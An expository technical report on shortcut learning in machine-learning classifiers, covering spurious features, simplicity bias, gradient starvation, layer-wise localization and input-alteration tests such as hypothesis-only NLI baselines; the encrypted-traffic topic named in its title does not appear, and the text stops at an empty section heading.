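# Shortcut learning in classifiers, and the case of encrypted traffic identification

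## What a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the data its developers collected, but not where they intend to use the model. A model meant to recognise cows may respond to the grass that cows usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. The failure is hard to notice because developers usually test the model on examples held back from the same data, where it still gets a high score. It occurs in image recognition, language processing, medical diagnosis and programs that try to identify which application produced encrypted network traffic.

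In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term "shortcut learning" for a range of failures that researchers had studied separately, for example as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). One of their cases is a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scans, and this gave reasonably good predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Researchers still use different terms for these failures, and Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that each research community still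 refers mostly to its own work.

### Building and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers collect examples with known labels instead of writing the decision rule by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. A program could match the labels by storing the examples, so before training, the developers randomly split the examples into a training set and a test set. They train the classifier on the first and use the second only to measure its performance on examples that were not used in training.

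Randomly dividing the data makes the training and test sets samples from one distribution, meaning that the same process generated their cases and the same procedure selected them. Such a test set is usually called i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy misleads when some classes are much larger than others, a problem that *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists among the common errors in published work. If 900 of 1,000 examples belong to one of two classes, a program that always answers with that class is 90 percent accurate. Macro-F1 corrects for this by taking the plain average of a score called F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision,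 the share of the program's assignments to a class that are right, and recall, the share of the class's members that the program finds. The program in the example has an F1 of 0.95 on the large class and 0 on the small one, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. But a shortcut that works for every class raises macro-F1 just as it raises accuracy, because both are computed on the same test set.

### Rules that pass the standard test

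Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules, and illustrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right.

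Most conceivable rules fail even on the training set. For example, answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel fails because both shapes are white. Some rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues name three rules that pass both the training set and the i.i.d. test set, which use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. People would expect the network to use shape, but it learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other positions. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same operations at every position in an image, so what a model learns depends on its design as well as on the data.

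No i.i.d. test could have revealed the problem, because every star in the test set was also at the top right or bottom left, so the location rule and the shape rule gave the same answers. A larger test set would not have helped, since it would only have given a more precise estimate of performance on a distribution with the same pattern. Separating the two rules requires pictures for which they give different answers.

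Real shortcuts usually have exceptions, so a few test examples do separate the rules, but average accuracy hides them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study data in which a simple feature agrees with the label in most cases. A rule that uses only this feature is wrong on exactly the examples where the two disagree. If those examples make up 10 percent of the data, the rule is 90 percent accurate, but this figure does not show that all the errors fall in one group. Developers also tend to choose between models using a validation set, which is held back from the same collection. Delzer and Bender point out that this set often contains the same correlations, so it too overstates how well a model will generalise.

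A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation in the data, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates the terms and distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world before anyone collects data. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water, so photographs of them tend to have water in the background. Others come from distorted sampling, as when a signature appears mostly on the pictures of one kind of bird. Models can learn shortcuts from either kind.

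The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, one whose link to the label should hold wherever people will use the classifier. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the difference precisely using a training distribution and a deployment distribution. A spurious feature adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. Read literally, this definition includes a feature that becomes noise in deployment but excludes one whose link to the label reverses, because a reversed feature is still informative to anyone who knows about the reversal. A looser definition, which requires only that the training link not hold in deployment, covers both.

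### A worked example

Suppose two labels, A and B, are equally common, and the classifier receives two features, each pointing to A or B. The core feature points to the true label 80 percent of the time, and the shortcut does so 95 percent of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent, so the shortcut is equally likely to be right whether or not the core feature is.

If the core feature points to A, that observation is 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as likely under A as under B. For the shortcut the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Because the features are independent given the label, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. The log-odds in favour of A are therefore a sum of two terms:

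log-odds = ± ln 4 ± ln 19 = ± 1.39 ± 2.94

Each sign is plus when the feature points to A and minus when it points to B. The best possible classifier answers A when the sum is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sum always has the sign of the shortcut's term, so the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. The core feature affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 98.7 percent (odds of 76 to 1) when the features agree and 83 percent (odds of 19 to 4) when they disagree.

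The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature is right or wrong, first for the training and test data and then for two deployments where only the shortcut has changed.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Training and test | Shortcut becomes noise | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76 | 40 | 4 |
| right | wrong | 4 | 40 | 76 |
| wrong | right | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 10 | 19 |
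| **Accuracy of the best classifier in training** | | **95** | **50** | **5** |
| **Accuracy of the core feature alone** | | **80** | **80** | **80** |

No other rule scores higher on the training data, and a developer who removed the shortcut would see the test score fall by 15 points. The loss appears only in deployment, and it can't be detected from the classifier's confidence. In the reversed case, when the two features agree, the classifier still reports 98.7 percent confidence but is right in only 4 of every 23 cases, or 17 percent. The shortcut can do harm without failing completely, because the core feature alone would do better once the shortcut agrees with the label less than 80 percent of the time.

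The shortcut has this much influence because the core feature is imperfect. If the core feature were always right, its log-odds would be infinite and the shortcut would add nothing. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) contains a related result for linear models, with causal features in the role of core features: an ideal fit gives the non-causal features no weight on average when the causal ones are measured exactly, and some weight once measurement error enters. (The way networks learn can favour a shortcut even when the core feature is perfect.)

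A well-known image task has almost the same structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with each digit coloured red or green. The label marks whether the digit is below five, but 25 percent of labels are flipped at random, so shape agrees with the label only 75 percent of the time. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), colour agrees with the label in 80 percent of one training set, 90 percent of the other and 10 percent of the test set. An ideal model that used only shape would be 75 percent accurate on all three sets. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two binary features, as above, and calculates that the ordinarily trained predictor is wrong 90 percent of the time once the correlation between colour and label reverses.

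### Leakage, shortcuts and shift

Data leakage is another possible cause of a high test score followed by poor performance in use. It occurs when training or the model's input includes information that would not be available in real use. The clearest case is a contaminated test set, in which test examples also appear in the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect of copying 20 percent of the test examples, with their labels, into the training set. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Across eight datasets and three types of model, copying raised the score by an average of 1.52 percentage points, with a larger gain for random forests (2.55 points) than for logistic regression (0.65). Using test labels to choose or encode features raised the score more.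 Selecting features using all the labels, before splitting the data, added 1.93 points, and replacing each category of a variable with the average label of its members across the whole dataset added 2.42. Preparing the data using test inputs but not their labels had little effect. Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset changed the score by about 0.01 points, and filling in missing values with medians from the whole dataset changed it by about 0.1. The datasets were small and tabular, and several were so easy that the score had little room to rise. Sharma warns that leakage can have a much larger effect in practice.

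Developers can remove this kind of leakage by splitting the data properly, but a shortcut remains because the bias is present in every part of the collection. Developers need examples from other conditions to expose it.

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A shortcut fails under a shift that breaks the spurious link but leaves the core relation intact. Other shifts change the core relation. If a new form of pneumonia looked different on a scan, even a model that relied only on the lungs would fail, and its developers would need new labelled scans.

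Researchers can rarely be sure that the core relation has stayed the same, but Tanaka and colleagues found a setting where they can. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem, using features computed from sampled values of the function to be minimised. Both algorithms consider only the order of those values. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values unevenly without changing their order, so the algorithms behaved exactly as before and the right answers stayed the same. The share of variance that the full model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect explained 0.45 both times, so it did much worse than the full model on the original values but better on the stretched ones.

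Some authors define leakage more broadly. Kapoor and Narayanan, who found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields, define it as any spurious relationship that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data. By that definition, the X-ray model is a case of leakage through biased sampling. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that the literature has no formal definition of leakage, and also counts spurious information built into a dataset. An advantage of the narrower usage is that the name of the fault indicates the repair. Even so, one fault can lead to the other. When images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the patient. The contaminated split then rewards a shortcut that a split by patient would have exposed.

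### Non-causal features and features that will not last

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when the two variables have no causal link and are associated only by coincidence or through a third variable that affects both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from this definition. The definition has practical appeal because causal relations often persist when other associations change. In an example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model without causal constraints had lower error than a constrained one on data like its training data, but higher error once the correlations among the features changed.

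A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be stable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, because the phase of the moon governs both. Yet a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well for as long as it was used.

Few researchers apply the causal test. Bell and Wang classified 287 machine learning papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and some papers gave more than one. The most common reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data (126 papers). Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), harmful (80), or unlike anything a person would use (53). Only 12 papers gave a causal reason. The rest of this report uses the deployment-based meanings of "spurious" and "core".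 A feature is spurious if its link to the label is not expected to hold where the classifier will be used, whether or not the link is causal.

Bell and Wang identify a weakness in this definition, which is that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say which new data they mean. Every correlation fails under some conceivable distribution, so if features had to work everywhere, all of them would be spurious. The definition is usable only once someone has specified the deployment, and the same feature can be a shortcut in one deployment but not in another. For a pneumonia model meant for new hospitals, the metal token is a shortcut. If the model served only the hospitals that supplied its training scans, and pneumonia rates there stayed the same, the token would still predict the label, although a doctor might object that it reveals nothing about the patient's lungs.

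## Why training favours shortcuts

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended deployment, but training uses only the collected examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, averaged over the training examples. Using any feature that helps predict the label in those examples lowers the loss, even if the feature will stop predicting the label in deployment.

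In the worked example with two features, this was enough to produce a shortcut, because the spurious feature was right more often than the core feature. Mistakes on rare cases also add little to the average loss. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the training images. The network was right on 94.6 percent of test images but on only 40.4 percent of the blond men. The lower figure is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both label and shortcut value. In data with the training set's proportions, the errors on blond men lower average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

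This explains why networks learn shortcuts that improve the fit. They also learn shortcuts when a core feature would fit the data equally well or better, because of how training searches for a solution.

### Simple features come first

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each adjustment from a small batch of examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of this procedure to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly treated it as an advantage, since it could explain why networks able to memorise their training data still do well on new data.

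In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples have high values and all negative examples have low ones, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four pieces.

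Shah and colleagues then built datasets that contained both kinds of feature and measured which ones a trained network used. They shuffled one feature's values among the test examples, which removed its relation to the label. If accuracy fell to 50 percent, the network had depended on that feature, and if the outputs stayed the same, the network had ignored it. Networks trained on one simple feature and 249 five-band features, each perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 percent accuracy, so the five-band features were not too hard to learn.

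The same happened with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their outputs. One of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs.

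Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Their data had a simple one-piece feature, a three-band feature and *d* − 2 features of pure noise. After training, the weights on the one-piece feature were roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band feature, and the three-band weights had hardly moved from their random starting values.

Simplicity bias can even lower accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100 percent. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on test data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 99.9 percent, so they had probably memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

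Shah and colleagues built all these datasets for their experiments, and they conjecture that their findings extend to natural data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers rely on such partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. In a photograph of a cow, nobody can count the straight pieces that "grass" or "cow" would need.

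### Why the remaining features stop improving

Once a network has learned an easy feature, the others receive a weaker training signal. The logistic loss, which is standard for two classes, shows why. Write the label *y* as +1 or −1 and the network's output as *f*. The product *m* = *yf* is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example and its derivative are

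ℓ(*m*) = ln(1 + e^−*m*)  and  dℓ/d*m* = −1/(1 + e^*m*)

The size of the derivative determines how much an example contributes to the next weight update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6, so examples the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing.

Now suppose the output is a weighted sum of a core feature and a shortcut, each +1 or −1, and the core feature is always right. The core feature's weight is still zero, while the shortcut's weight has been growing. The table gives the size of the gradient for the core feature's weight.

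| Weight on the shortcut | Shortcut always right | Shortcut right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.018 | – |
| 6 | 0.0025 | – |

In the last column, the shortcut's weight stops growing at ln 19 = 2.94 as long as the core weight stays at zero. At that point, the gradient contributions from the 95 percent of examples that fit the shortcut and the 5 percent that contradict it cancel. Both groups still push the core weight upwards, and each contributes half of its remaining gradient of 0.095. If the shortcut has no exceptions, its weight keeps growing and the gradient for the core feature keeps shrinking towards zero.

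*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. A feature can therefore be easy to learn because it is frequent or because it is simple.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to *j*. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two are slightly coupled, meaning they partly share the same examples. Their proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights, and such a network does not learn new features during training.

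Their experiments used ordinary networks. In one, two curved groups of points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used only the horizontal direction, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisers did not change this. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test set, ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy, against 73.0 percent for a network trained on grey images. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the margins from growing, raised accuracy to 68.4 percent. That fits the starvation account, though Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test environment.

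Gradient starvation is harmless when the dominant feature still predicts the class in deployment. It may even help, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that it might have overfitted.

### Failure with a perfect core feature

Classifiers can learn a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, but Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur found that classifiers rely on spurious features even when the core feature determines the label completely. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), they trace this to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

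Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Reaching that margin on many varied examples usually takes larger weights than reaching it on a few. So a classifier can keep its weights smaller by relying on the shortcut for the majority of examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and using the core feature mainly for the exceptions.

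A rough calculation shows when using the shortcut reduces the total size of the weights. Let *V* be the size of the weights needed to give all examples a margin of 1 with core features alone, and *v* the size needed to give that margin only to the exceptions without misclassifying the rest. Suppose the shortcut adds 1 to the margin of each majority example and subtracts 1 from that of each exception. The core features must then give the exceptions a margin of 2, which takes weights of size 2*v*, while the shortcut itself needs little weight if its values are large. If *v* is a fifth of *V*, the total is only about 0.4*V*, so the max-margin solution uses the shortcut. If *v* is close to *V*, using the shortcut this way doesn't reduce the total. The theorem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* similarly shows that the weight on the spurious feature must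 be large when the ratio of *v* to *V* is near 0, and small when it is near 1.

Statistical skew arises because gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution slowly when the shortcut agrees with the label in most examples. Even if that solution ignores the shortcut, developers stop training long before reaching it. In the linear model behind the table above, with a perfect core feature and a shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time, the shortcut's weight at first grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. It later levels off at ½ ln 19 = 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing logarithmically with the number of steps. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, the shortcut's weight is a fifth of the core weight after about 36,000 steps, and reaching a tenth takes nearly 1,600 times as many. This classifier still correctly classifies the examples where the shortcut is wrong, but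 it may fail in a deployment where the core feature is fainter or the shortcut more pronounced.

### Many rules fit equally well

The collected data often do not determine which rule a network should learn. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that have the same test accuracy but behave differently in deployment. Models that differ only in their random starting weights can score alike on the test set and differently on harder tests.

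In the dataset with one simple feature and many five-band features, for example, a classifier that uses only the simple feature is 100 percent accurate, and so is one that averages the evidence from all 50 features. A small change to the simple feature misleads the first classifier, whereas misleading the second requires changes to many features at once.

Underspecified training can still consistently favour one solution. Shah and colleagues found that three quite different kinds of network came to rely on the same simple feature, and that a disturbance designed to cause errors in one also caused errors in the others. Training several networks and comparing their answers would therefore not have exposed this shortcut.

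### A theorem about a shortcut that suppresses the core feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked the competition between a simple and a complex feature throughout training. Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples, called the minority. The remaining numbers are noise.

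The network has two layers, and SGD trains both of them on the logistic loss with new examples in every batch. Earlier work had proved that if the third number is uninformative, such a network learns XOR in about log(*d*)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The theorem covers the case where λ is much smaller than 1/log(*d*). After about the same number of steps, and with probability close to 1, the network's accuracy is near 100 percent on majority examples and near 0 percent on minority examples, and it tends to these limits as *d* grows.

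The proof follows the weights of each neuron. At the start all outputs are close to zero, so every example contributes equally to the gradient. The part of a neuron's weights that responds to the shortcut and the part that responds to XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut part gets an initial push about √*d* times larger, so after a short time the network's answer is just the third number.

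The rest of training is an example of gradient starvation. As the margin γ on the majority examples increases, their contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^−γ, so the XOR part grows more slowly. The minority examples still contribute strongly, but there are too few of them to stop the shortcut's weight from growing.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks with binary inputs, one core feature and one shortcut, trained without reusing any example. Its most important restriction is on λ, which must be such that the share of exceptions tends to zero as the inputs get longer. The proof needs this only for the later phase, so the shortcut still dominates early in training when the share of exceptions is fixed.

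With a fixed share, the network can still learn XOR in the later phase. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the shortcut's weight rose too far and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons began to respond to XOR. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, while other neurons kept the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with an idealised model of a single neuron. The shortcut's weight settles where the majority and the minority pull equally hard, and from then on the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

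*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the remaining gradient from the earlier table, which was 0.095 for λ = 0.05. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05, it overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps when 10 percent of examples are exceptions, about 1,700 steps when 1 percent are, and about 11,400 steps when 0.1 percent are. So a network can appear to have missed the core feature because its developers stopped training too early.

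### Where in the network shortcuts arise

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers of an image network cause the loss of accuracy. They made two versions of each dataset, a skewed one in which a shortcut predicted the label almost perfectly and a clean one in which it was uninformative. The shortcuts were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 images (small pictures of ten kinds of object), the background in Waterbirds, and gender in the CelebA hair-colour task. The digit came in a strong and a weak form, and the CIFAR-10 figures below are for the strong one.

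They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies in parallel, on clean and skewed versions of the same batches. In one experiment, the early blocks learned only from clean data and both copies shared them, while the second copy's later blocks learned from skewed data. This counterfactual training shows what the later blocks would have learned if the skew had never reached the early ones. Swapping the two kinds of data gives the opposite case. Tsoy and Konstantinov defined two measures, both based on error rates on clean test images:

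- Spurious feature encoding by the early blocks is the error of the fully skewed network minus the error of a network with clean early blocks and skewed later ones.
- Core feature forgetting by the early blocks is the error of a network with skewed early blocks and clean later ones, minus the error of the fully clean network.

Extending the early part one block at a time shows how much each block adds to the rise in error. The table gives each addition as a percentage of the total rise for ResNet-18, a common image network. Tsoy and Konstantinov started from a version pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Block 0 is nearest the image, and block 5 is the final layer.

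| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit in CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, gender in CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, digit in CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, gender in CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mainly forget the core one, and that no single block accounts for the whole effect. "Shallow" is relative here, because although encoding comes before forgetting in every network, encoding of the gender shortcut peaked in block 4 in all four designs they tested. Only the transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, encoded the CIFAR-10 digit mostly in blocks 1 and 2.

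### Core features that the network encodes but underuses

The forgetting figures for the final layer also help determine whether the core feature is missing from the network. They measure the share of the extra error that disappears when the final layer is trained on clean data and all other layers on skewed data. Across the pre-trained networks with the strongest skews, this share was between 67 and 88 percent. The earlier layers had therefore kept most of the information about the core feature, but the final layer gave it too little weight.

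A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 images with digits behaved similarly, so the result does not seem to depend entirely on pre-training, which gave the other networks useful features before they were trained on the skewed data. The ResNet-18's error on clean images was 48.4 percent, compared with 7.0 percent after clean training. Retraining only the final layer on clean images removed 74 percent of the difference, leaving an error of about 18 percent. Whether last-layer retraining works also depends on the core feature being present, as does the separation of neurons into two groups in the XOR simulations.

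These results seem to contradict those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored every complex feature. Part of the discrepancy comes from what the researchers measured. Shuffling a feature shows whether it affects the output, but a feature can be present in the hidden layers without affecting it. That difference in measurement can't explain the proof for networks with one hidden layer, where the weights on the complex feature barely changed.

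Exceptions to the shortcut probably matter too, because they maintain the gradient for the core feature. Their number alone does not determine the outcome. The core feature survived when fewer than 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images had a digit that contradicted the label, yet the simple feature with 95 percent accuracy crowded out better ones despite failing on 5 percent of examples. Memorisation may explain the difference. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, they too have large margins and stop contributing to the gradient. Memorisation was impossible in the XOR simulations, which used new examples in every batch, and harder in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, which randomly cropped and flipped the images.

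A direct test would be to train a new final layer for the networks that ignored the complex features, using data in which the simple feature is uninformative. High accuracy would mean the networks had encoded the complex features without using them, while accuracy near chance would mean training had prevented even the hidden layers from encoding them.

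## Tests that alter the input

One way to tell a shortcut from a core feature is to alter the inputs and see how the answers change. The horse Clever Hans failed such a test. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, he relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

Researchers can train a new classifier on altered data to learn what information the data contain. They can also give altered inputs to an existing classifier to learn what information it uses, but its answers may change just because the altered inputs differ from its training data.

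### Removing the part that should be needed

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on only part of each input, chosen because it should not be enough to do the task. If the baseline still does much better than always giving the most common label, that part contains clues to the label.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the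 hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0 percent of SNLI, where the most common label accounts for 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, against about 35 percent for the most common label.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues suspect the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the sample entailment in the SNLI guidelines contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became typical of entailments.

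Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same test on ten datasets. On six, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these six, which researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published result using both sentences was 80.6 percent. On the other four datasets, the model gave the most common label every time, but those datasets may still contain clues that a different classifier might find.

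A high score can also have a legitimate cause. Poliak and colleagues point out that a model may judge a hypothesis from general knowledge. For example, "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a hypothesis from a dataset of school science questions, is likely to be true whatever the premise.

A partial-input baseline also can't show whether a model that receives the whole input uses the clues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that used only the baseline's clues would get every hard example wrong, so this model must also have used the premise. Some of the difference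 may also be because the hard examples are harder in other ways.

Deleting easy examples does not reliably clean a dataset. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a new clue.

Replacing crowd workers with language models did not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns. SNLI remains in use, and in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) the words most indicative of contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

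### Changing only the suspected cue

A counterfactual edit changes the suspected cue in an input and leaves everything else the same, including the correct label. If the predicted label changes, the classifier probably depends on the cue. The main alternative explanation is that the edit also changed something else.

Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can write such edits, and writing them by hand is slow. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both steps for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. For MultiNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172. Statistical tests on one part of the data, repeated on another, selected ten that were associated with a label.

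The next step tests whether a trained classifier uses these patterns. One language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation is unchanged. The pattern counts as a learned shortcut if the edits cause a statistically significant drop in the probability of the associated label, and the drop meets a minimum size (3 percentage points in the NLI experiments).

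By this criterion, BERT, a pre-trained language network, used nine of the ten patterns, and the related network RoBERTa used six. The largest effect came from removing a word-overlap pattern, in which the two sentences share more than two words. This lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

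The pattern most strongly associated with its label failed the test on both networks. It combined a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and the odds of contradiction were ten times as high with the pattern as without it (odds ratio 10.01). Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. However, the edits lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, so the pattern seems to have failed because the result was not statistically significant. It occurred in only 1 percent of contradictions, which left few examples to edit. The three patterns that only BERT used are better evidence, since removing them changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

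In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. Word overlap is especially hard to isolate because reducing it means rewording a sentence, which can also make the inference harder.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews, where the selected patterns were groups of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". BERT used none of the five patterns they could test in one dataset and none of the eight in the other, with average changes of 0.3 and 0.7 points. This was a useful check against false alarms, though it covered only one network and one training run. An edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it in other words, so the result shows only that BERT did not need those particular words.

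### Inserted cues in language models

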